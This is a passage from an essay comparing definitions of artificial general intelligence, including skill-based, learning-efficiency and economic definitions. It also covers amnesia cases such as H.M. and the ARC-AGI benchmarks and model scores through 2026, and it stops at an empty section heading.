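The sum covers every environment with limited rewards that a computer could simulate, and K is the same quantity as H, the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about a millionth.

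Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated rule, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also produces those four numbers, but its fifth number is 58. People who set intelligence tests mark 58 as wrong, and Legg and Hutter agree. Because the weights are unequal, the No Free Lunch theorem doesn't apply to their measure.

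By this measure, Deep Blue ranks very low because it succeeds in only one fairly complicated environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation, since that learner earns some reward in many simple environments. An agent that remembers two steps instead of one ranks higher, and one that also plans a step ahead ranks higher still. Legg and Hutter illustrate planning with a playground slide, where resting at the bottom brings a small reward every turn, while climbing brings nothing until the agent slides down and gets a larger reward. An agent that considers only the next reward never climbs.

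This measure does not penalize built-in knowledge. Legg and Hutter consider Block's machine, which looks up all its replies, and answer that if an agent does well in a very wide range of environments, "we simply do not care whether the agent is efficient". Slow learning does lower the score, because an agent misses early rewards while it discovers what brings them. A system that started with the right answers would therefore score higher than one that had to learn them, whereas Chollet's formula would give the first system no credit.

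The two measures also treat simple patterns in nearly opposite ways. Legg and Hutter's rewards continuing 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, and it gives the simplest environments the most weight. In Chollet's, the same task has zero generalization difficulty and adds nothing to the score, because the simplest rule that fits the first four numbers also gives the fifth. Michael Timothy Bennett's *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) describes Chollet's definition as a descendant of Legg and Hutter's and says that both equate simplicity with generality. Both do depend on algorithmic complexity, but generalization difficulty is meant to discount tasks where the simplest rule is enough.

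Bennett's other criticism is stronger. He points out that one can make any software agent optimal by Legg and Hutter's measure by choosing a suitable reference machine, because the machine determines which environments have short descriptions and therefore count most. Legg and Hutter admit that changing the machine can change the ranking. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine is simple, but concede that nobody has found an elegant solution. Their measure therefore depends on someone's choice of what matters, as Chollet's does, though Chollet makes the choice explicit by giving each task a value and theirs is implicit in the choice of machine.

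### Wang's adaptation with limited resources

Pei Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. This means that a system has limited speed and memory, and that new problems, including kinds it has never met, can arrive at any moment and must be dealt with in time. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is an ability that never changes. He would say that a thermostat has no intelligence, however much work it does, and that an ordinary program that sorts a list perfectly has none either.

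The three definitions handle a learner's starting knowledge, its resources and the range of tasks differently:

| | Starting knowledge | Computing power and time | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | No penalty | Unlimited | Every computable environment, with more weight on simple ones |
| Chollet | Lowers the score | Not in the formula | Tasks that the evaluator values |
| Wang | Not a measure of intelligence | Scarce by definition | Whatever problems arrive |

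Legg and Hutter argued that adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence is either superfluous or wrong. If limits are unavoidable, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If someone discovered a far more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to say that the machines using it weren't intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller.

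Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, and that people don't usually think it intelligent to work through every possibility and pick the best. Yet AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score for universal intelligence, basically works that way. Nobody could build AIXI, because it would have to calculate K. The rat example is a good reason not to divide a score by brain size, but it doesn't answer Wang's point, because the imagined rat solves problems as quickly as a person does. A rat that needed a thousand years for each problem would seem much less clever.

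Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes treating intelligence as the rate at which skill changes. On a graph of skill over time, an ordinary program is a flat line, however high. A typical machine-learning system rises during training and then levels off, while an adaptive system keeps rising. People all start from about the same point, so their skill level is a fair guide to how fast they learn, but computers can start at any level, so the same inference doesn't work for them. Wang notes that the original IQ score was also a kind of rate, since it divided a child's mental age by their real age.

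This is close to Chollet's view, as Wang recognizes, but a slope over time doesn't measure how efficiently a system uses information. If two systems improve equally in a day, one after seeing ten examples and the other after a million, their slopes are the same, but Chollet's formula would usually rank the first much higher. Wang also doesn't expect a single number to conclusively measure a system's intelligence. Any test has to use particular problems, and choosing them introduces a bias, so he treats each test as one more piece of evidence.

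Under Wang's definition, a system has adapted if it adjusts sensibly to its past experience, even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, to bring the definition closer to how people talk about intelligence in animals and human experts. Chollet's formula accounts for success through the threshold, so a learner that adapts sensibly but never reaches it on any task scores zero, the same as a thermostat.

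## Objections to learning efficiency, and definitions that require both skill and learning

The learning-efficiency definition ranks the three-year-old above the thermostat, as its supporters wanted. But it must also work for experts who no longer learn, people who reason well but remember nothing new, and quick learners who never get very good. Ranking any of them clearly wrongly would count against the definition, just as the collection of 12,000 machines counts against OpenAI's wording.

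### The frozen expert

A machine could diagnose illness better than any doctor in its hospital and still score about zero as a learner, because it had all the skill it needed when it arrived. Its makers might have trained it for years and then frozen it, so that nothing in the hospital changes it and it forgets each patient when the consultation ends. Chollet would call this machine a skill program and credit the intelligence to whatever produced it.

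Defining intelligence by learning efficiency seems wrong if it denies intelligence to a machine that can diagnose a patient whose symptoms are unlike anything in its training. The machine might ask questions, order two tests, rule out the obvious causes and find the right one, then forget the case an hour later. A defender can reply that the machine did learn what was wrong with this patient, even though it didn't retain it. This fits Chollet's view that a real exam counts as further training.

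The reply works, but it makes the score depend on what counts as one task. If the task is diagnosing patients in general, the machine has the whole solution at the start and scores zero. If each strange illness is a separate task, the machine starts with part of a solution, works out the rest from a few test results and may score quite high. The definition doesn't specify which division to use. Chollet allows a skill program to "adapt to novel situations within the task", so the same reasoning can count as skill or as learning.

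Supporters should choose the finer division, since otherwise working things out doesn't count under their definition. A machine that only matched each patient to the nearest stored case would still score close to zero, and few people would object. But "learning" would then include solving any problem one hasn't solved before, which most people would call thinking.

### Amnesia with a normal IQ

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on Henry Molaison, known as H.M., whose epilepsy had left him unable to work. Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, which people need to form lasting memories of facts and events. Molaison's seizures became less disabling, but he could no longer remember new events.

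The psychologist Brenda Milner described his condition with Scoville in 1957, in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*. When H.M. took a set of tests in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953 and had already forgotten a conversation from just before he entered the room. His IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation. On a memory test, also scaled so that 100 is average, he got 67. He learned none of the harder word pairs, and practice didn't help. Yet the tests found no loss of reasoning or abstract thinking. Other patients of Scoville's, most of whom had schizophrenia, had similar operations:

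| Patient | IQ | Memory score |
|---|---|---|
| H.M. | 112 | 67 |
| D.C., a doctor | 122 | 70 |
| M.R. | 123 | 81 |
| I.S., whose operation spared the hippocampus | 122 | 125 |

D.C. believed he had arrived at the hospital the night before, although he had been there for six weeks. He drew a dog and an elephant, and half an hour later he didn't recognize the drawings as his own.

Good reasoning and bad memory can coexist for decades. According to *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*, H.M.'s IQ was 116 at age 44 and 112 in his early seventies. The combination also occurs in people who were not Scoville's patients. *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients* describes seven people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, whose IQs averaged 105 and who had no cognitive problems apart from memory.

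Chollet writes that his definition covers memory as well as fluid intelligence. It therefore seems to imply that H.M. lost much of his intelligence in the brain surgery that damaged his memory, but the 1957 report found "no impairment of personality or general intelligence".

Defenders can answer, as they did for the frozen expert, that H.M. could still learn within a single problem. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* reports that he could hold information in mind for about 30 seconds, and a puzzle in an intelligence test stays in view while the test-taker works on it. He would score about as well as other adults if the scope consists of puzzles that take a few minutes, but close to zero if it consists of occupations that take years to learn. He also kept some lasting forms of learning. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* notes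 that he acquired new motor skills and learned the layout of his house by walking through it every day.

Both verdicts have some basis, since H.M. could reason as well as before but could not have trained for a new profession. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes another amnesic patient, with a verbal IQ of 116, who had to give up his PhD. Intelligence tests usually predict how well people will learn, but not in people with amnesia. So H.M. is a good counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires learning over days and months. He doesn't refute a definition that also counts learning over minutes, though anyone who uses that definition should specify which timescale they mean.

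The economic definition has no advantage here. A machine with H.M.'s profile would fail at most jobs, and so fail the Charter's test, because few employers could use a worker who forgets an instruction as soon as he turns to something else.

### A quick learner with a low ceiling

Which of two machines counts as more intelligent under a learning-efficiency definition can depend on the skill threshold. Suppose two machines, Quick and Steady, are learning the same trades. Quick reaches a beginner's level in any trade after a handful of examples but never improves further, while Steady needs many more examples but becomes an expert. Quick is more intelligent if the threshold is a beginner's level, but it scores zero if the threshold is an expert's level.

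Chollet anticipated this difficulty. He argues that we can't meaningfully compare the efficiency of systems that reach very different levels of skill, so testers should set one skill threshold that every system can reach. For comparisons with people, he suggests the level of a human expert. But Quick can't reach that level, so his rule allows a comparison only at the beginner's level, where Quick wins.

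The second version of the formula does better, because it uses the highest skill each learner can reach, which Chollet calls its potential. Say that skill runs from 0 to 1 and that the evaluator values each level at the same figure. Quick peaks at 0.3 with an efficiency of 2, and Steady peaks at 0.9 with an efficiency of 0.5. The formula multiplies value, skill and efficiency:

- Quick: 0.3 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.18
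- Steady: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.41

Steady now comes first, as most people would expect, but only because two of the three numbers measure how good the learner gets. Efficiency alone would put Quick first. The learning-efficiency definition can avoid the low-ceiling objection only by also requiring skill, and somebody has to decide how much skill is enough.

### An efficient learner of trivial worlds

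A box has two switches and a lamp. The switches have four combinations, and the lamp can be on or off for each, so 16 different rules could connect the switches to the lamp. A program tries each combination once and then predicts the lamp perfectly. No learner could reliably do this in fewer trials, yet nobody would call the program intelligent.

The formula gives the right answer here. After four trials the program has every result, so the generalization difficulty is zero and so is the score. If the program stopped after three trials, it could only guess the fourth result, unless its maker had built in a hint, which would count as a prior.

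A harder case for the learning-efficiency definition would be a program that works out any simple rule for colouring rows of tiles from two examples and applies it correctly to rows of new lengths. It generalizes and needs little experience, but it can do nothing else. Chollet's answer is to restrict the scope of tasks that count. He writes that humans "wouldn't even perceive as intelligent" a system whose tasks had nothing in common with ours, so an evaluator can assign tile-colouring a value of zero.

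But then the definition relies on somebody's list of tasks that matter, as the economic definition does. This objection has some force because Chollet's own test, ARC, consists of puzzles about coloured grids. He treats success on them as a sign of a broader ability, and he says that the makers of such a test should check whether success on it goes with success at a range of real-world tasks. Until someone has checked, a high score could reflect only skill at grid puzzles.

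### A slow learner who ends up able to do everything

Suppose a machine learns almost nothing from each practice case and needs a billion of them to learn a trade. Its makers supply them in simulation, and it eventually does every existing job better than people. Its score would still be tiny, because the formula penalizes all the relevant information it failed to take in. A bright apprentice who can't yet do any of these jobs would score far higher.

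It matters whether "every job" includes new ones. If the machine can now learn a brand-new trade from a few examples, it has become an efficient learner, although its training was slow, and it would score well if measured from the end of that training. If it can't, it would fail with a new disease that has only forty known patients, though the apprentice might manage. Nobody could supply a billion cases, and simulating them would require knowing how the disease behaves.

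The remaining case is a machine that does all of today's work extremely well but can adapt to new work only at enormous expense. Ranking it below the apprentice in intelligence is defensible, but that ranking does not help predict which of the two will change the labour market.

### The argument from impact

One objection to learning efficiency as a definition is that a machine's effects depend on what it can do, however efficiently it learned. A bookkeeper can lose her job to a machine whether it learned accounting from ten ledgers or ten billion, and an attack on a power company can do the same damage however many examples the attacking system needed. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind base their definition in *Levels of AGI* (2023) on what a machine can do, which they consider easier to measure than whether it thinks and more important for judging its effects.

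*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, supports part of this argument. It lists strategically important systems that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that could engineer a pandemic pathogen, one that could run sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and one that could make human labour obsolete by doing almost all tasks better and more cheaply. If one of these arrived first, a government that waited for AGI before acting would act too late.

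Chollet concedes that performance on a task is "a perfectly appropriate and effective measure of success" if the whole aim is to do the task as originally specified. He thinks the measure becomes deficient when people need a system to handle situations its makers didn't plan for, adapt as the task changes, or take on other work.

This condition limits how far the argument from impact reaches, because few jobs stay as originally specified. Safety tests have a similar problem. Suppose testers check a system on Monday for fifty dangerous skills and find none. If the system learns quickly, it may pick up one of them from a manual on Friday, whereas the result for a slow learner stays accurate until somebody pays to retrain it. Learning efficiency is therefore evidence about a system's future effects, while a list of skills describes its present ones. The argument from impact is a good reason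 for governments to measure skill first, but it doesn't settle what intelligence is. It also gives anyone looking more than a few months ahead a reason to measure both skill and learning efficiency.

### Levels of AGI

Shane Legg, who devised universal intelligence with Marcus Hutter, also co-wrote *Levels of AGI* with Morris and other DeepMind researchers. The paper replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a grid that rates how well the system performs compared with people and whether its abilities are narrow or general. The grid's examples date from 2023, and the paper presents them as approximate.

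| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri | None yet |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

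From the competent level up, a system is compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared with that of literate people. A general system must cover a wide range of non-physical tasks, "including metacognitive abilities like learning new skills". The requirement to learn new skills excludes the collection of 12,000 machines, however well each one works, and the performance levels exclude the three-year-old.

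Morris and colleagues treat learning as one more thing a system can do, so the clause doesn't conflict with the principle that only capabilities count, not the processes behind them. They don't ask how the system acquired the abilities it already has. The slow learner would qualify if it could learn new skills by the end of its training, and the billions of practice cases wouldn't count against it.

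"Levels of AGI" places OpenAI's definition at its virtuoso level and argues that its competent level best matches most other definitions. It criticizes OpenAI's definition for leaving out abilities without a clear price, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, but acknowledges that these may show up indirectly in novel sales or the success of chief executives. It also recommends testing with tasks that people value in a broad sense, whether or not anyone pays for them.

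The grid gives little guidance on how to score learning. If testers ask a model to learn a board game it has read about, good play shows that it already knew the game, and the grid has no term for priors to correct for this. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) gives more detail, listing kinds of learning an AGI should be capable of, such as forming concepts, linking events that occur together, learning from rewards and punishments, and copying a skill from someone else. The list helps testers decide what to test, but they would still have to make sure the material was new to the machine.

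Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel raise a different objection, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). The grid has five levels of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general. They propose five levels of generality too, based on how many different tasks a system has mastered. That would give partial credit to a system that does a hundred kinds of work. It would also give partial credit to a large collection of single-purpose machines, unless the scale kept the requirement to learn.

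### Ten abilities of an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides that adult's mind into ten abilities, following a theory of human intelligence that grew partly out of Cattell's work on fluid and crystallized intelligence. Each ability is worth ten points, and 100 points means AGI. The scores for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, are uneven:

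| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

OpenAI has released much stronger models since, so the totals reflect the state of its models in 2025. The zeros for storing memories matter more to the dispute over definitions. The tests check, for example, whether a system can remember the ending of a novel draft a user showed it yesterday. GPT-5 could read the whole draft but kept nothing from it after the conversation ended. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "amnesia", and the comparison with H.M. is fair, since he could also reason about what was in front of him.

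Proponents of definitions that require both skill and learning warn that workarounds can hide a model's inability to learn from experience. Engineers can paste weeks of earlier work into a prompt or let a model search a database of documents. But these proponents argue that long prompts are expensive and don't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience, and that searching files doesn't replace a memory built from experience. The objection is strongest for skills. An amnesic patient with a good notebook can look up a colleague's name, but no one can learn to play the violin from written instructions alone. The objection is weaker for facts, where a system that reliably takes notes and reads them may do the job as well as one that remembers.

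The scoring rewards both skill and learning, but gives more points to skill. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. Storing memories is worth ten points. Adaptation, a part of on-the-spot reasoning, is worth one, and tests whether the test-taker can infer an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 missed that point. H.M. would have lost ten points for his amnesia, and perhaps a few more on items such as questions about a long film, so he could have scored in the high eighties while being unable to learn a new profession. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge the problem and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. They also acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable.

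The definition deliberately leaves out economic know-how. Its standard is what an educated person can typically do, not the combined expertise of surgeons, lawyers and engineers, and the score isn't meant to predict automation. The paper keeps money out of the definition because a product can be valuable without being intelligent, as the iPhone is, having generated billions of dollars. It uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for an AI that could replace almost all workers, which would also have to do physical work. Separating the two ideas is sensible, because a system could then be AGI and still be bad at most jobs, as many well-educated adults would be if they had to start tomorrow.

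### Adapting quickly to tasks that matter

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, would drop the word "general" altogether. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), he, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues argue that even people aren't general. Many consider Magnus Carlsen the greatest chess player in history, yet a program that easily beats him is not especially hard to write. On this view, people seem general to themselves because they don't notice the problems they can't think about.

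Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that a brain could in principle learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain ever has enough of them, so people can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. Both sides may be right, because Hassabis and Musk are describing a brain without those limits. Chollet largely agrees with LeCun about how specialized people are, but he still calls the breadth that people have "general".

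The replacement, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. It is measured by how fast it learns new skills. It doesn't need to have those skills already, and it may specialize. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a machine that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry to be worse at each task than a specialist, and they see no reason to want one machine for both.

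They also criticize each rival definition. They say the Charter's is impossible to assess, because a tester would have to check an ever-growing list of tasks. They argue that Legg and Hutter's is infeasible, because no finite system could do well in every environment a computer can simulate. They call Chollet inconsistent, because he describes human intelligence as general and then admits that it is general only in a limited sense. This objection is mainly about the word "general", and they describe his definition as the closest to their own. They disagree with him more seriously about measuring progress against people, which he considers necessary and they consider a distraction.

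Speed doesn't account for priors, so a system with the skill already built in would seem to adapt instantly. Like Wang's rate of change in skill, it also doesn't account for how many examples a system needs, so the slow learner with a billion practice cases could do very well if its computers were fast enough. That may be the right result for someone who cares about impact, but it isn't the one Chollet wants.

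The definition also needs a way to decide which tasks outside the human range are useful. Goldfeder and colleagues mention economic value and social agreement as possible standards and leave the choice to others. Using economic value would bring the definition close to the Charter's, with "can learn to outperform" in place of "outperform". This would be an improvement in one way, since a system that can learn new work isn't tied to the list of jobs at a particular date. It would also be more demanding, because "any task humans can do" goes well beyond the Charter's "most".

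### Strange intelligence

All of these proposals assume that one can combine skill and learning into a level, a score or a speed. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny that anyone can do so without making arbitrary choices. They understand intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they argue that there is no correct way to sort and weigh the many possible goals and environments. One model might give a machine an intelligence of 3.56, they write, and an equally plausible model would give a very different figure.

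They apply this to skill and learning, arguing that crystallized and fluid intelligence are too different to weigh against each other in a straightforward way. H.M., for example, had an IQ of 112 and a memory score of 67. The average is about 90, which describes neither his reasoning nor his memory.

The problem is worse for machines because their abilities go together in unfamiliar ways. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman results in one area and mistakes in another that no person would make. They argue that one ridiculous error doesn't refute a system's intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people are stupid. A high IQ score doesn't prove a system's intelligence either, because psychologists designed IQ tests for humans, and the scores at best indicate broader ability only in humans.

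Their argument rules out a single correct scale, but many comparisons don't need one. Suppose system A scores 80 for skill and 40 for learning, system B scores 50 and 70, and system C scores 30 and 20. With equal weights, A and B tie at 60, and a slight change in the weights can put either one ahead, so asking which is more intelligent is pointless. But A and B both score higher than C under any weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept something similar when they say that chess programs are narrower than people on almost any plausible measure.

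Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case is less convincing for people than for machines. They stress the weak correlations that the psychologist Howard Gardner reported, but people's scores on different intelligence tests do correlate.

### Criteria for judging the definitions

Even if no definition is simply correct, some may suit a particular use better than others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, assesses how suitable each type of definition is for settling public claims that AGI has arrived. It rates each type as high, partial or low on five criteria: whether competent people could agree on the outcome of a test, whether the definition requires breadth, whether it states if the system must act autonomously, whether it specifies whom or what to compare the system with, and whether the same rule gives comparable results over time.

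| Type of definition | Agreed test | Breadth | Autonomy stated | Comparison stated | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Most economically valuable work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of performance and breadth | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Ten abilities of an educated adult | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
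| Learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The learning-efficiency definition does better than the economic one here, but some of the ratings are open to dispute. It gets a high mark for having an agreed test because of the ARC puzzles, since nobody can calculate the formula itself. The economic definition gets only a partial mark for stating its position on autonomy, on the ground that the position is only implied, although OpenAI's definition of AGI begins "highly autonomous". A fairer criticism would be that OpenAI never says how autonomous. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself and says that the framework still needs tests with independent raters. He also refuses to add up the marks because a total would hide the disagreements that the table is meant to show.

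He then applies the framework to a common claim, that today's systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the first type of definition could confirm it. The "well-educated adult" comes from the ten-ability test, which requires a system to match that adult in everything, but people who make this claim apply the comparison only to tasks they have picked. Newer systems might change the verdicts, but anyone who makes the claim still has to say which standard they mean.

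A separate audit of power records who wrote a definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies the verdict, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. OpenAI wrote the Charter and can revise it, and ARC Prize publishes its tests but controls their design. Aguilera Briones thinks such interests matter when a definition serves as a public standard, but that they don't make the definition false.

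The framework rests on the view that these definitions are partly value judgments. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some terms in politics, art and morality remain in dispute because they praise as well as describe. Aguilera Briones thinks "intelligence" is similar enough that better evidence about machines won't end the argument. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about which capacities count as intelligent.

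People can still have good reasons to choose one definition over another, because some serve a given purpose better. Aguilera Briones notes that a standard for triggering safety measures should tolerate false alarms, because acting late is worse than acting early. That tolerance would have been a serious flaw in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, where a false alarm could have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

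## Tests of learning on unfamiliar tasks

In 2019 Chollet published his formula along with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the first of three tests meant to compare how efficiently people and machines learn. ARC Prize now calls it ARC-AGI-1, and added ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. For years these tests provided some of the best evidence that machines couldn't learn new things as people do. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored over 95% on all three.

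### What the tests hold fixed

To control for prior knowledge, ARC Prize limits the knowledge its tasks require to core knowledge. This term, from the work of developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, covers ideas that people have at birth or acquire very early, typically before age four. These include objects that hold together and persist, agents that pursue goals, simple arithmetic, and geometry such as symmetry or being inside something. ARC-AGI-3 also allows basic physics such as gravity and bouncing. It excludes letters, digits, recognizable pictures of things like keys, and conventions such as green for "go".

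ARC Prize limits experience by showing test-takers very little. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle comes with at least two solved examples, and the median is three. ARC-AGI-3 games come with none, and the player learns only by making moves, which the testers count.

Hidden test sets make it harder for developers to prepare for particular tasks. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, ARC Prize published 25 of them as samples and kept 110 back. It calls 55 of the hidden games semi-private because testing AI companies' models requires sending the games to the companies' servers, where they could leak. It guards the other 55 more closely and uses them for its prize contest. The hidden games are harder than the published ones and mostly work by different rules.

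### A puzzle from ARC-AGI-1

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 consists of pairs of coloured grids in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The grids are up to 30 cells by 30, with ten possible colours. The test-taker has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) lists some typical rules, such as completing a pattern, moving objects as if gravity pulled them, or removing everything except the largest structure.

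Here is an invented puzzle of the gravity type. In the first example, a red square floats above a grey line along the bottom of the grid, and in the solution the square rests on the line. In the second example, the grey line runs down the left edge, and a blue L-shape moves from the middle of the grid to rest against it. The test grid has a grey line along the top, with a green square some way below it and a yellow square below that.

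The rule "things move to the grey line" fits both examples, while "things fall down" fits only the first. So the solver moves the green square up until it touches the line, and the yellow one up until it touches the green one. Neither example showed one shape blocking another. The solver has to already have the core knowledge that solid things don't pass through each other and that a moving shape keeps its form.

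People find most of these puzzles easy and typically solve one in about 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two people who tried the original hidden set scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every puzzle.

### A game from ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and has up to five keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

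To check that a new game differs enough from an older one, ARC Prize considers whether one program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate programs. If so, the games are probably too alike. This is a practical use of relative algorithmic complexity. ARC Prize also requires that random play almost never wins a level after the first.

One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played it in a special set-up that let it write and run code. Astra started with navigation, writing a program to solve mazes, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols move. Another program checked its predictions against the screen, so Astra could tell when its model of the game was wrong.

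Without code, Astra relied on notes. In another game, s5i5, coloured parts can change length and rotate. Astra invented a shorthand for the game and wrote one plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. Another note listed where to click for each control. ARC Prize had seen other models take notes, but found Astra's unusually precise.

These games test more than the puzzles do. A puzzle presents all the evidence at once, but a player has to decide which evidence to look for, as the adults did when they chose their own tests on the blicket machine. The player also has to guess the goal.

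### Scoring by number of actions

To set a human baseline, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to play games for 90 minutes at a test centre in San Francisco. They received no instructions and got a $5 bonus for each game they finished. Ten people tried each game. For each level, ARC Prize ranked the people who completed it by number of actions and used the middle person's count as the baseline. If four people completed a level, the baseline is the third person's count.

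If *h* is the baseline and *a* is the number of actions the machine used, its score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a ceiling of 115%. (The formula as printed in the paper squares the ceiling too, which would give 132%.) If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 would score 1%. Squaring punishes machines that try everything until something works. In practice, ARC Prize stops a machine at five times the baseline, when it could earn at most 4%.

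Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first to 5 for the last, so a machine that matched the baseline on the first four levels but couldn't finish the fifth would score 10/15, or 67%. The overall score is the average of the scores for all the games.

Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a machine can compute for any length of time between moves without affecting its score. The score therefore roughly measures experience in Chollet's sense and, like his formula, ignores computing power. The measure is rough because one move may reveal a new rule while another may reveal nothing.

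ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that "Humans score 100%," but this doesn't mean that an ordinary person would get full marks. ARC Prize considered a game for the test if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished, and for many games six or more did. Suppose four of ten people finish a level, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions. The baseline is 40, so they score 115%, 115%, 100% and 44%. The other six score nothing, so the average for all ten is 37%. A machine at the baseline matches the middle person among those who succeeded, which is better than most people who tried.

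### Scores from 2020 to mid-2026

For the first five years of ARC-AGI-1, making language models bigger and training them on more text barely improved their scores, though it made them better at nearly everything else. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that GPT-4.5, a much larger model, reached only about 10%. Chollet concluded that scaling models up in this way doesn't produce flexible intelligence.

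In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length about each problem before answering, scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's spending limit of $10,000. With 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" and said people would have to update their intuitions about AI. He also noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on the published ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

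ARC-AGI-2 kept the same grids but combined several rules in each puzzle, and people needed about five minutes per puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported that o3 scored 3%. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ddxgz reports in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that the next releases, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In July, GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%.

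Those early scores understated what the models could do. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University had built software that let a model search its own record of a game by writing code. With it, the model finished all three games then public, using about as many actions as people did. Part of the model's difficulty had been remembering a long series of large grids.

### Two harnesses, two scores

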